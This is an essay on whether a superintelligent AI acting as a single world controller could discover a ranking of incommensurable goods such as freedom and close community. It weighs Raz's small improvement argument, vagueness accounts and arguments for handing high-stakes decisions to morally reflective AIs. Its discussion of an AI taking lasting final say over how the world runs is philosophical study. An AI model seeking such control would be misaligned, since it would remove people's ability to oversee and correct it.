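# Could a superintelligence's moral knowledge answer the objection from incommensurable goods?

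## The objection to a single AI controller and the goods it would have to rank

A single controller is one agent with lasting final say over how the world runs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the word "singleton" for such an agent in 2005, according to the 2023 Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons*. Writers on the subject usually have in mind a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any person at every kind of thinking. People who expect a singleton tend to assume that an AI could redesign itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human civilisation. They also tend to assume that advanced technology concentrates power, so that a single party, or a group of AIs acting as one, eventually dominates.

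Much of the writing on a single AI controller deals with one that has the wrong aims. But even a benevolent controller would face conflicts between good things. It might leave people to settle most of these themselves. If it instead fixes one ranking of goods and applies it to everyone, it is a value-setter, and value pluralists object that some important goods have no ranking. One reply is that these goods only look unrankable to us, and that a much wiser mind would see which comes first.

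### Several goods and no master good

Value monists hold that only one thing, usually happiness, is good in itself and that everything else is good so far as it contributes to that. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic goods, which can't be reduced to each other or to one master good. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) gives love, knowledge, piety and justice as examples. It also links pluralism to the variation of values between cultures and to a recent turn in AI research towards systems that accommodate many viewpoints. But the pluralism that matters here is a view about the goods themselves, which is separate from whether people agree about them. There could be one correct ranking even if people disagreed about everything, or no ranking of two particular goods despite universal agreement.

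Its best-known advocate is Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas. According to the summary in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), Berlin considered liberty, equality, loyalty and justice objectively significant, but often both incompatible and incommensurable. Incompatibility and incommensurability are easy to confuse.

Suppose a controller could create one of two societies. In the first, people choose their work, faith, partners and home, and have few ties they did not choose. Many move often, and some end up alone. In the second, people grow up in close communities that teach them, care for them when they are ill and remember them after they die. These communities expect a good deal in return, and anyone who leaves gives up most of what they have. Both societies are decent places to live. But communities become looser as they become easier to leave, so no society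 can fully provide both free choice and close community. These goods are therefore incompatible, but incompatible goods can sometimes be ranked. A person who has time for only a concert or a long dinner in one evening can still know which would be better. Calling the two societies incommensurable adds the claim that neither is better than the other and that they are not equally good either.

### What the terms mean

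Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas", which share only the idea that two things lack a common measure. *Incommensurable Values*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Andersson and Hsieh (2025) revised in June, gives a careful set of definitions.

Some authors call goods incommensurable when they can be ranked but the difference in their value can't be measured. Oatmeal, for example, is a better breakfast than cereal, though nobody can say by how much. This would pose little difficulty for a controller, at least when it knows what each option will lead to, because a ranking is enough for choosing between two certain outcomes. The philosopher James Griffin used the term "trumping" for a relation in which any amount of one good is worth more than any amount of another.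 This would pose little difficulty either, since a controller that put liberty above everything else in this way would still have a ranking.

In the stronger sense, which is the one that causes trouble, two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. They are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations, the two definitions pick out the same pairs. Ruth Chang, who wrote the 2013 entry, thinks there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". On her view two options can be incommensurable and still comparable, so incomparability is the stronger claim. We can call any comparison in which two options appear incommensurable a "hard case", whatever the explanation turns out to be.

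Comparisons also need a respect in which one thing is better than another, such as being a better breakfast or a better way of making money. Philosophers call this respect the covering consideration, and some of them argue that a comparison without one makes no sense. Things to which the consideration does not apply at all are merely noncomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing the number four and the colour blue for tastiness. The two societies can be compared on narrow considerations, since the first clearly gives people more freedom and the second clearly leaves fewer people alone. The difficulty appears only when someone asks which society is better overall, and a value-setter has to answer that question. It could get a clear result by picking a narrower consideration, but that choice would then settle the matter and would need its own defence.

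Pluralism does not by itself imply that any options are incommensurable. One option may be better overall than another even if they display very different values, as when a great good of one kind is compared with a trivial good of another. Monism may not rule out incommensurability either. Chang points to John Stuart Mill, who held that pleasure is the only good but that it has quality as well as quantity, so two pleasures might not be comparable. A list of basic goods is therefore not enough to show that the options in hard cases are incommensurable, as they seem to be.

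### The small improvement argument

The main argument for incommensurability starts from an example that the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz gave in 1986. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. It seems to follow that the two are equally good, and that she might as well toss a coin.

A slightly higher salary would make the legal career better than it was. If the original legal career had been exactly as good as the musical one, this improvement would break the tie, and she ought to become a lawyer. But the better-paid legal career still does not seem better than the musical one, so the two careers were not equally good to begin with.

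Chang gave this reasoning its name, the small improvement argument, and a general form. Write A and B for the two options and A+ for a slightly improved A, with the covering consideration the same throughout:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted principle, that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If both careers scored 100 and the extra salary raised the legal career to 101, law would beat music, contradicting premise 3. The same is true of any other shared score, so the careers cannot score equally. Premise 1 rules out either scoring higher, so no pair of scores fits the premises.

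The argument requires only that some range of improvements fail to decide which option is better. Larger differences may still decide it, and a very successful legal career may well be better than thirty years as an unsuccessful clarinetist. If two options were exactly equal, there would be no such range, because even the smallest improvement to one would make it better than the other.

The two societies fit the same pattern. If the first abolishes a minor permit that people used to need before moving house, it becomes slightly freer and, other things equal, slightly better. Someone who could not rank it against the society of close communities before the change probably still could not do so afterwards.

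Earlier writers had used similar reasoning about preferences, including R. Duncan Luce, who published a version in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa. Raz's conclusion is much stronger because it is supposed to be about the value of the options. If a person has no preference between two careers, and still has none when one comes with a small bonus, that is a fact about her, and she may simply not have made up her mind. Raz's argument is supposed to show something about the careers. It therefore depends heavily on premises 1 and 3, which both deny that one thing is better than another. In a hard case, people can report with confidence only the weaker claim that they do not see either option to be better.

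### The objection and who holds its parts

The objection to a value-setting AI draws on different writers, and no single text sets out all of it. It runs roughly as follows. A value-setter needs a ranking of goods, but no such ranking exists for some of the goods that matter most to how people live, such as freedom and close community. Any ranking the controller applies will therefore treat an open question as settled. People who would have lived by the lower-ranked good lose it, and nobody can truthfully tell them that it was worth less. Good intentions do not help, because the problem is the attempt to rank these goods.

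Several recent writers on AI defend the part of the objection about goods. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) draws on Berlin, Chang and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to argue that it is misleading to treat every conflict of values as material for one calculation. However, it conflates incomparability with incommensurability, and Chang's view fits its argument poorly because she holds that the options in many of these conflicts can be compared. *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a forum post that introduces a 2025 journal article, presents incommensurability as a possible obstacle to aligning powerful AI with human values.

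The philosopher Austin Spizzirri gives the fullest version of the objection in *The Specification Trap* (2026). The argument starts from the utility function, the standard device for telling an AI what to aim at, which assigns a real number to each state of the world. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the function must rate the freer society above, below or level with the other. If the societies are incommensurable, all three ratings are false, and no utility function represents their value correctly. An engineer might respond by giving up the single number and keeping a list of options that no other option beats on every count. Spizzirri replies that the system must still act on one of them, and will use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a human.

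*The Specification Trap* covers more than a world controller. It accepts that fixed values are often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside, but objects to them in autonomous systems whose abilities outgrow what their designers wrote down. It argues that three problems make fixed values insufficient for keeping such systems aligned. One is pluralism. Another is that facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. The third is that an AI's own activity tends to create situations that its fixed values do not fit. The paper therefore supplies the premise about goods, but the application to a single controller has to come from elsewhere.

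Critics of singletons raise the concern about power, but mostly for reasons other than incommensurable goods. The argument in Palladium is that a lasting singleton is impossible. Any mind or state large enough to run the world would split into factions with their own interests, and its values would go out of date as it changed the world. If that is right, no lasting controller will exist to impose its values. Pluralists grant that a stable controller could exist but question whether it could rank the goods as its job requires.

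The writer Jack Despain Zhou comes closer to the objection in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), where he denies that there is any "view from nowhere" about humanity. He thinks of every person and every group as a coalition of competing wills, which no settlement can satisfy all at once, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers". But this argument is about wills, and it would still hold if someone discovered a complete ranking of goods. People who lost out would still have lost, even if what they wanted really was the worse good. A wiser mind could therefore answer the objection from incommensurable goods without answering Zhou's.

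People in the AI industry, as well as philosophers, now debate whether to give an AI such a position. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios in November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI in favour of keeping people in charge. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. Axios stood by its story.

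### A hidden ranking or a missing one

Some people today also defend the reply from superior wisdom, or come close to defending it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, a critical essay on the idea that people should entrust their future to AI, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. The quoted remark does not mention rankings of goods, but anyone who trusts such an AI to choose between the two societies on their merits, rather than at random, assumes that the merits favour one of them.

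This assumes what *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) calls the axiom of rational convergence, which holds that rational agents would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. The paper explores an approach to AI safety that does without the axiom and treats disagreement as permanent. But even if the axiom is true, it is not enough to support the reply, which requires ideal reasoners to converge on a ranking of the two societies. They could instead all conclude that the two are incommensurable.

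There is still good reason to take it seriously. Suppose someone fills two large jars with mixed coins and asks a friend which holds more money. The friend cannot tell. Someone then adds a penny to the left-hand jar, so it holds more than it did, but the friend still cannot tell whether it holds more than the other. People respond in the same way to the lawyer and the clarinettist. But each jar holds an exact amount of money, and the friend would be wrong to conclude that neither holds more and that the amounts are not equal, just because he cannot see which holds more.

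On the ignorance reading, hard cases are like the jars in that a ranking exists but we do not know it. The ignorance may be curable, meaning that more information or better thinking would remove it, as counting the coins would, or it may be incurable. If the coins go into the sea uncounted, it is still true that one jar held more or that both held the same, but no one can find out which.

On the value reading, there is no ranking to know because of the nature of the goods. Spizzirri adopts this reading outright and attributes it to Berlin, saying that the incommensurability is structural and "there is no right weighting to know". He relies on Berlin's authority and on the evident fact that we lose something important in some conflicts, whichever way they go. That fact is weak evidence because, as Griffin pointed out, a loss can be irreplaceable even when the options are comparable. Someone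 who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream and takes two scoops of it over one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Similarly, people could mourn the close communities even if the freer society really were better.

Some philosophers defend a further possibility, indeterminacy, in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better than the other. They compare it to the case of a man with thinning hair who is borderline bald, where even an exact count of his hairs would not settle whether he is bald.

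A superintelligence could therefore supply the missing verdict on the two societies only if the ignorance reading is true and the superintelligence could gain the knowledge we lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the second condition open in its account of the ignorance reading, noting that getting all the relevant knowledge may be difficult in practice, or impossible.

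## The view that a ranking exists and could be discovered

People often resolve comparisons that once looked hopeless. For example, a student who cannot choose between two universities might visit both, talk to a few graduates and find that one is clearly better for her. She lacked knowledge she could acquire, and the optimistic form of the ignorance reading holds that the same is true in every hard case.

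### What a chooser may not know

Someone choosing between Raz's two careers may lack facts about them, such as how many evenings the law firm will take up or whether she will still enjoy playing the clarinet at fifty. She may also be unclear about what she means by a "better career", for example whether it includes what the career does for her children or only what it does for her. Even if she knew all this, she might not know how much each good counts, such as how much artistic satisfaction would make up for an insecure income.

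A superintelligence would plausibly learn a great deal about the options by studying the records of millions of working lives and forecasting how many people would end up alone in a society of free choice. Its forecasts would be far better than ours, though still limited, because small events can have large effects decades later. It could also clarify the concept of "better" by finding where people switch between meanings of the word and working out what follows from each. But if people's usage leaves the meaning open, there may be nothing more to discover, and someone has to pick a meaning.

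How much each good counts is harder to learn, because no instrument measures it. One method is to reason from easy comparisons to hard ones. Suppose, as a large simplification, that a society's value is a weighted sum of its scores for freedom and community, with weight w on freedom and 1 − w on community. Suppose also that people agree that a society scoring 9 for freedom and 2 for community is better than one scoring 5 and 4. Then w must be above 1/3. If they also agree that a society scoring 6 and 7 is better than one scoring 9 and 4, w must be below 1/2. A harder case compares a free society scoring 9 and 3 with a close-knit one scoring 5 and 6. The free society is better if w is above 3/7 and worse if w is below it. Since 3/7 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, the two easy judgments don't settle the hard case, but a few more might.

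A superintelligence could collect far more of these judgments, discard the ones that came from bias or inattention, and notice inconsistencies that people miss. This is probably the best reason to think that it could learn how much goods count. But the method needs reliable judgments close to the threshold, which is where people stop having them. It also assumes that w has one correct value, so showing that it does would take a separate argument.

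Philosophers have argued for a complete ranking in several ways, but anyone who believes in such a ranking has to reject premise 1 or premise 3 of the small improvement argument in each hard case, usually without knowing which. If either career is better than the other, premise 1 is false, because it says that neither is better. If the two are exactly equal, the improved career A+ is better than B, so premise 3 is false. Exact equality between such different things would be a coincidence, so premise 1 will usually be the false one.

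### When anyone may conclude that there is no ranking

The legal philosopher Donald Regan defended a complete ranking in a 1997 collection of papers on incommensurability. In the collection's *Introduction*, Chang calls his argument "a tenacious defense" of the claim that one of the three standard relations (better than, worse than or equally good) always holds.

Regan argues, in part, that we are rarely entitled to conclude that there is no ranking. Someone who compares two careers and finds no answer has learned only that she hasn't found one yet. To assert premise 1, she needs a reason to believe that neither career is better, and it is hard to say what that reason would be. Feeling torn is not enough, because people also feel torn when one option is better and they don't know which. The great difference between law and music is not enough either, since people confidently rank very different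 things when one is much better. As long as she could have thought for longer or imagined the two lives more vividly, she should say only that she does not know. The same applies to premise 3.

This is a good objection to confident pluralists, but it supports suspending judgment. Failing to find a ranking does not justify concluding that one exists, so Regan also needs a positive argument. According to *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022), he bases this argument on the requirements of practical reason and applies it to "good" in the sense used by G. E. Moore, who thought goodness was a simple property that we cannot define in other terms.

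Chang gives an example of why practical reason might require comparisons. The judge of a piano competition has to award first prize for musical talent to either Anastice or Beatrice. If nobody can compare their talent, the judge has no justification for choosing either one. The fact that Anastice played the judge's favourite Chopin would not justify choosing her. If all justified choices work like this, we can justify a choice only if we can compare the options.

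Chang thinks there is good reason to accept this dependence, but rejects Regan's conclusion because options on a par are also comparable. A simpler problem is that we may need a ranking to justify our choices and still not have one. If the two societies have no ranking, perhaps nobody can justify choosing one over the other in the way the piano judge should.

### A common measure in desire

Chris Kelly argued in 2008 that incommensurable values are impossible. He starts from the widely accepted view that good things are those that merit desire, and adds that a thing's value is proportional to the strength of the desire it merits. Strengths of desire fall on one scale, so values do too, and every state of affairs has a place in a complete ordering. Either one of the two societies merits a stronger desire than the other, or both merit desires of exactly the same strength, whatever people happen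 to want. Premise 1 is therefore false if the merited strengths differ, and premise 3 is false if they are the same.

If this worked, it would supply amounts as well as a ranking. But it assumes that each thing merits one particular strength of desire, and a thing might merit any strength within some range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that also explains value through attitudes. On that account, one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and the two are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. One reasonable person could then prefer the free society and another the close-knit one, without either making a mistake.

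Dorr and colleagues object to Rabinowicz's account on logical grounds. On his account, X is at least as good as Y when reason requires us either to prefer X or to be indifferent. But reason might require one or the other without requiring either in particular. X would then be at least as good as Y, and Y would not be at least as good as X, yet X would not be better than Y, which is very hard to accept. Even if this objection defeats Rabinowicz's account, it does not show that everything merits a desire of exactly one strength, which is the step Kelly needs.

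### The pattern of hard cases

Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, defends the ignorance reading directly, under the name "epistemicism", and has two arguments for it.

One argument for the ignorance reading is that it leaves less unexplained. If we compare one legal career with a range of musical careers, from miserable to magnificent, the worst musical careers are worse than the legal one and the best are better. On the ignorance reading, the musical careers change from worse to better at a single point, possibly with an exact tie there. On the value reading, they change twice, from worse to incommensurable and then from incommensurable to better. A pluralist has to explain why there is a zone in the middle and why it starts and stops where it does.

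This gives the ignorance reading some advantage, though I doubt it would persuade a committed pluralist. The ignorance reading also needs an explanation of why there would be a single point at which one more pound a year makes music better than law, and nobody has one.

 The pluralist can also say that the zone exists because law and music are good in different ways.

Forrester's other argument is that ignorance explains the pattern of hard cases well. Hard cases tend to involve options of different kinds when neither is far ahead, and their range has blurred edges, since nobody can say which musical career is the first to be clearly better. A sailor judging by eye which of two ships is nearer can tell when the gap is large, but not when it is small. Every judge has a margin of error, which is probably wider when comparing goods of different kinds. The edges look blurred because we do not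 know exactly how wide that margin is.

This explanation supports the hope of learning from a superintelligence, because a better judge would have a narrower margin of error and so fewer hard cases. Any judge of limited precision would still face some, however, and goods could all be commensurable even if nobody could ever find out how some of them compare. Like Regan and Kelly, Forrester has to reject premise 1, or premise 3 if the options are exactly equal.

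### The logic of "better than"

Dorr and colleagues start from comparative words such as "better", "taller" and "funnier". They defend Comparability, the principle that if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other, where F is any adjective that comes in degrees. The "if" clause excludes odd questions, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two. Each of the two societies is at least as good as itself, so Comparability implies that one is at least as good as the other.

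Their evidence includes inferences that people make without hesitation. Someone who hears that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's will conclude that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incommensurable, this would be a mistake, because Taylor's could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. The inference seems equally safe for other adjectives, even made-up ones.

An opponent could reply that people just assume the papers have a ranking. To test this, Dorr and colleagues imagine someone saying that Taylor will get only an A minus even if her paper is better than Kyle's. If "better" presupposed that the papers have a ranking, listeners who doubted this should object, as they would to talk of Ryan's Ferrari if Ryan had no car. But the remark seems fine, even if one paper is better written and the other more accurate.

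They also argue from chains of careers, using the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that is not good. Suppose that musical career A+ pays ten dollars a year more than musical career A, that a legal career B is incommensurable with both, and that A+ just counts as a good career while A just fails to. If B is good, it is better than A, and if B is not good, A+ is better than B. Either way, B is commensurable with at least one of them, which contradicts the supposition. So the line between good careers and the rest cannot fall between A and A+. But the small improvement argument seems to work equally well at any salary, so the line cannot fall anywhere, and either every career is good or none is.

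A pluralist could say that incommensurability disappears only at that line, but the same problem would then arise for "very good" and "extremely good". The alternative is to reject the principle. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments that rely on it and defends the possibility of incomparability, which Dorr and colleagues deny. Rejecting the principle means accepting that a good career may not be better than one that is not good. This sounds wrong in general, but it is less strange when a barely good career is compared with a nearly good one of a very different kind.

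Dorr and colleagues think the small improvement argument fails because "better" is vague and people hear "not better" as "not definitely better". Heard that way, the premises may all be true, but they no longer show that there is no ranking. Taken literally, the premises cannot all be true, although none of them is definitely false. Dorr and colleagues also think the argument proves too much. When the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that teaching one more class would have put one of them ahead.

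Even if all this is right, it shows only that a ranking exists. Comparability doesn't tell us which society is at least as good as the other, and the answer could be as hard to discover as the value of the coins lost in the sea. The coins do have a definite value, but Dorr and colleagues treat hard cases as borderline cases of a vague word, so their principle is compatible with there being no definite fact about which society is at least as good.

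It is also unclear how much the logic of English can settle about value. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can give a comparative a special meaning that breaks the rules, as logicians do when they call one claim "stronger" than another if the first entails the second. A pluralist could define a similar relation for goods and argue that it is the one that matters for governing people. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl also use Comparability to reach controversial conclusions about preference, credence and choice, and they grant that some readers will treat these conclusions as reasons to reject it.

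### Letting the wiser mind decide

Bostrom stated a general version of the reply from superior wisdom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His principle of epistemic deference holds that a superintelligence's beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. This is a reason not to write our present moral beliefs into an AI. One alternative Bostrom considers is to tell the AI to do what is morally right and rely on it to work out what that is.

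The principle of deferring to a superintelligence is sensible, but it does not favour the ignorance reading, because we should defer just as readily if the superintelligence reported that the two societies were incommensurable.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blogger's personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, goes further than deferring to an AI's beliefs. It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. These AIs should revise their values in response to moral argument, and before handing over these decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and good at philosophy. The proposal does not require a single controller, since there could be many such AIs, but their moral conclusions would direct most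 of the universe's resources.

Much of the case rests on comparing three futures. In an optimal world, the right values guide everything. In a compromise world, a bargain among reasonable moral views guides everything. In an unguided world, nobody aims at any particular set of values, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise one. An unguided world would then have less than one per cent of the value of an optimal one.

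The example behind these guesses comes from population ethics. Totalists think that a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare, while critical-level theorists think that adding a happy life is good only if its welfare exceeds a certain level. The ideal world of either theory could be almost worthless, or even bad, according to the other. So a small error about how much things count could lose nearly all the value that was possible. But this assumes that the right values rank possible worlds, with only a narrow range of them near the top. If many very different worlds were incommensurable and no possible world was better than any of them, a good future would be easier to reach, and people would lose less by keeping control.

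Bentham's Bulldog also rejects incomparability in *Incomparability Implies Nihilism*, which points out that a drive to the shops eventually changes which people exist, affecting billions, and argues that if many of them were incomparable with the people they replaced, the drive could never be good or bad. A pluralist can reply that the driver doesn't know who the replacements will be and would face the same uncertainty by staying at home. Bentham's Bulldog already treats unknown effects on comparable goods as neutral in expectation, and it is not obvious why unknown effects on incomparable ones should be different.

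AIs that reason well about morality might reach conclusions that seem alien to us. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise a compromise among the values that people would hold after reflection. They should not just reflect without limit and act on whatever they conclude. A deal could also leave Earth and its surroundings under familiar human values while the AIs direct distant space. This concedes a lot to pluralists, since nobody on Earth would have to live by the AIs' ranking.

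Another reply is that values will change greatly over long periods anyway, unless someone locks in today's values, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. Bentham's Bulldog also expects the future without a handoff to be bad by most people's standards, perhaps with terrible neglect of conscious digital minds. These points support letting moral reflection influence the future more than they support letting one ranking guide it, because values could also drift in different directions in different places, and both kinds of society might then survive.

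Bentham's Bulldog gives the reply that bears most directly on hidden rankings. Someone who would refuse a drink if she knew it was poisoned has a reason to refuse it now, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that we likewise have reason to pursue what we would want if we were wiser. But the drinker is missing a fact about the drink, and she already knows how much staying alive counts. Someone who cannot rank freedom against close community may have no such fact to learn, and the analogy works only if reflection would lead people to weigh these goods the same way.

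### When no fact seems to be missing

A common objection to the ignorance reading uses a case in which the chooser seems to know everything relevant. A woman tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She has just tasted all three, so it is hard to see what she has failed to find out. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the point more generally, writing that the imprecision in such comparisons "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

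Defenders of the ignorance reading can reply that she may know less than she seems to. People can miss small differences in taste. They cannot detect a few extra grains of sugar, for example, although enough grains make a drink clearly sweeter. To know which drink would be better overall, she also needs to know how each will affect her sleep, her health and other people.

They can also say that "all the facts" usually means all the facts about the options. A child who knows the length and width of two rectangles, but has never learned to multiply, may be unable to tell which has the larger area, and more measurements will not help him. Someone with a complete description of the two societies could be in the same position if she did not know how much freedom and community count. On this reply, we should expect hard cases to remain even when the options are fully described.

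The reply keeps the ignorance reading consistent, but it has two problems. The child can learn to multiply because there is a rule for finding areas, whereas pluralists deny that there is a rule for combining freedom and community. The appeal to unnoticed differences also does not explain the case of the more fragrant tea, because the drinker can taste the improvement and still cannot rank the tea against the coffee. A superintelligence's better forecasts could well settle the choice between two careers for a person who knows little about either. They would help much less in comparing the two societies once someone had described both in full, because how much each good counts would still be unknown, and a superintelligence's advantage on that question is much less certain.

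## The view that hard comparisons are vague, and what an all-knowing judge would say

Some philosophers think "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. On their view, asking whether the free society is better than the close-knit one is like asking whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Such comparisons are hard because "better than" is vague, as many ordinary words are, so what a superintelligence could learn about them depends on what vagueness is.

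### What makes a word vague

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, and some of these are harder to settle than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can check whether his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres is over 30. This leaves some cases unclear, and so do the charts she might try next, which do not separate fat from muscle. If no possible method could settle whether the boy is obese, he is an absolute borderline case, and the uncertainty probably comes from the concept of obesity rather than from her methods.

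Vague words also lead to the sorites paradox. A one-day-old baby is a child, and it seems that nobody stops being a child from one day to the next. But applying that rule 36,499 times implies that a person of about a hundred is a child, so the rule must be false. By ordinary logic, some people must then have a last day of childhood, which is also hard to believe.

The small improvement argument has a similar pattern. One more pound a year does not seem to make law a better career than music, although enough pounds would. If people are wrong to conclude that a single day never ends a childhood, they may also be wrong that a single pound never makes one career better than the other.

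### Broome's line of careers

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) compares one fixed option with a continuous line of rivals that get steadily better. The fixed option might be a career of travel and adventure, and the rivals secure careers that differ only in pay. A secure career is better if its pay is high enough and worse if its pay is low enough. Preserving a stretch of rainforest could likewise be compared with ways of exploiting it that bring in more and more money. Broome calls this a standard configuration and asks how the fixed option compares with the rivals in the middle of the line.

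The two societies fit the same arrangement, using the invented scores from earlier. The close-knit society stays fixed at 5 for freedom and 6 for community. It is compared with a series of free societies that all score 9 for freedom, with community scores rising from 0 to 9. The easy judgments put w, the weight on freedom, between 1/3 and 1/2. For every weight in that range, a free society is worse than the close-knit one if its community score is 2 or less, and better if its community score is 4 or more. For community scores between 2 and 4, which society is better depends on the weight.

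This middle stretch, like Forrester's range of musical careers, may contain a single switching point, or it may be a zone of incommensurability, where it is false that either society is better and false that they are equally good. Broome adds that it may be a zone of indeterminacy, where it is neither true nor false that the free society is better.

Broome argues for indeterminacy by considering the edges of a supposed zone of incommensurability. We would expect these edges to be blurred, because it is hard to believe that there is an exact salary at which a secure career stops being incommensurable with the adventurous one and becomes better. But Broome thinks the edges could not be blurred, because of what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.

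Suppose that secure careers paying between £40,000 and £60,000 are all incommensurable with the adventurous career, and that at £61,000 it is indeterminate whether the secure career is incommensurable with it or better. Then it is not false that the £61,000 career is better than the adventurous one, but it is false that the adventurous career is better, because it was not better even than the £60,000 career. By the collapsing principle, the £61,000 career is better, so the case was not indeterminate. The same reasoning applies to any salary near the edge. A zone of incommensurability must therefore have sharp edges, which Broome finds implausible.

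To support the principle, Broome imagines that Canberra names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who does not have one yet. The two candidates are Exe and Wye. It is false that Wye is greater, and not false that Exe is. Broome thinks choosing Wye would plainly be wrong, and that this could not be so plain unless Exe were greater. But it could also be plain because Exe may be greater and Wye certainly isn't, which makes Exe the safe choice whether or not Exe is greater.

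Even Broome's view, through the collapsing principle, implies that there is an exact salary at which "the secure career is better" stops being true. He admits this is paradoxical but accepts it as the lesser evil, because the statement goes only from true to not true, not to false. He also suggests that truth may come in degrees, so that a rise in pay can make it more true that the secure career is better without making it true outright. Piggins and Salles (2007) describe a social planner who feels that each of two states of society is to some extent better than the other.

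### Trouble for the collapsing principle

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, rejects the collapsing principle. In one of his examples, two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equal in every quality that certainly makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts. If it is indeterminate, then it is false that Beth is the better philosopher, and neither true nor false that Alf is. The principle implies that Alf is better, which would mean that rhetorical skill counts after all.

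Broome replied that the example assumes the one-sided indeterminacy that the principle rules out, so it does not show that such indeterminacy is possible. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, proposed restricting the principle to comparisons where it is clear which qualities count.

Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives a counterexample that neither defence can handle. Call one set of men "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, set B contains ten tall men and one who is borderline tall, and set C contains eleven tall men. It is false that A is settaller than B, but not false that B is settaller than A. By the collapsing principle, B is settaller than A, so B's eleventh man must be tall. It is also false that B is settaller than C, but indeterminate whether C is settaller than B. By the same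 principle, C is settaller than B, so that man must not be tall. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction.

Broome could restrict the principle to everyday words, but Elson has a counterexample that uses "better". A traveller prefers large countries to small ones but otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is not large, China is large, France is borderline large, and the three are equally good holiday destinations in every other way. The principle implies that France is better than Ireland, so France must be large. It also implies that China is better than France, so France must not be large.

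This looks decisive against the principle as Broome stated it. Without that principle, his argument no longer rules out a zone of incommensurability, which could have blurred edges. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, presents a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability. In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome offers two arguments for his view and says that neither is conclusive.

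### The argument from simplicity

Elson rejects Broome's principle but agrees with his conclusion, and argues for it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* on grounds of simplicity. The philosopher Henrik Andersson has also argued this way. Words that express values are vague anyway, and their vagueness would produce cases very like those that philosophers call incommensurable. So anyone who believes in a further phenomenon should say what it explains that vagueness does not.

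It is hard to deny that evaluative words are vague. For example, whether someone who gives £5 a month to charity is stingy depends on how rich she is. Since "rich" is vague, a borderline rich person who gives £5 a month is borderline stingy.

Comparisons can also be vague when they depend on several factors and it is unclear how much each one matters relative to the others. Suppose Hank has fewer hairs than Henry, but Hank's are spread over his whole head, while Henry's thicker hairs form a ring around his scalp. There may be no definite answer to which man is balder, because nobody has settled how much the number of hairs matters relative to their distribution. Similarly, it may be vague how much community makes up for a loss of freedom.

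This explains the pattern of hard cases that Forrester attributes to ignorance. Comparing options that are better in different ways requires an exchange rate, and the difficulty disappears when one option is better at every reasonable rate. Exact ties are rare because the options would have to be equal at every reasonable rate. The two societies in the example would tie only if they scored the same on freedom and the same on community.

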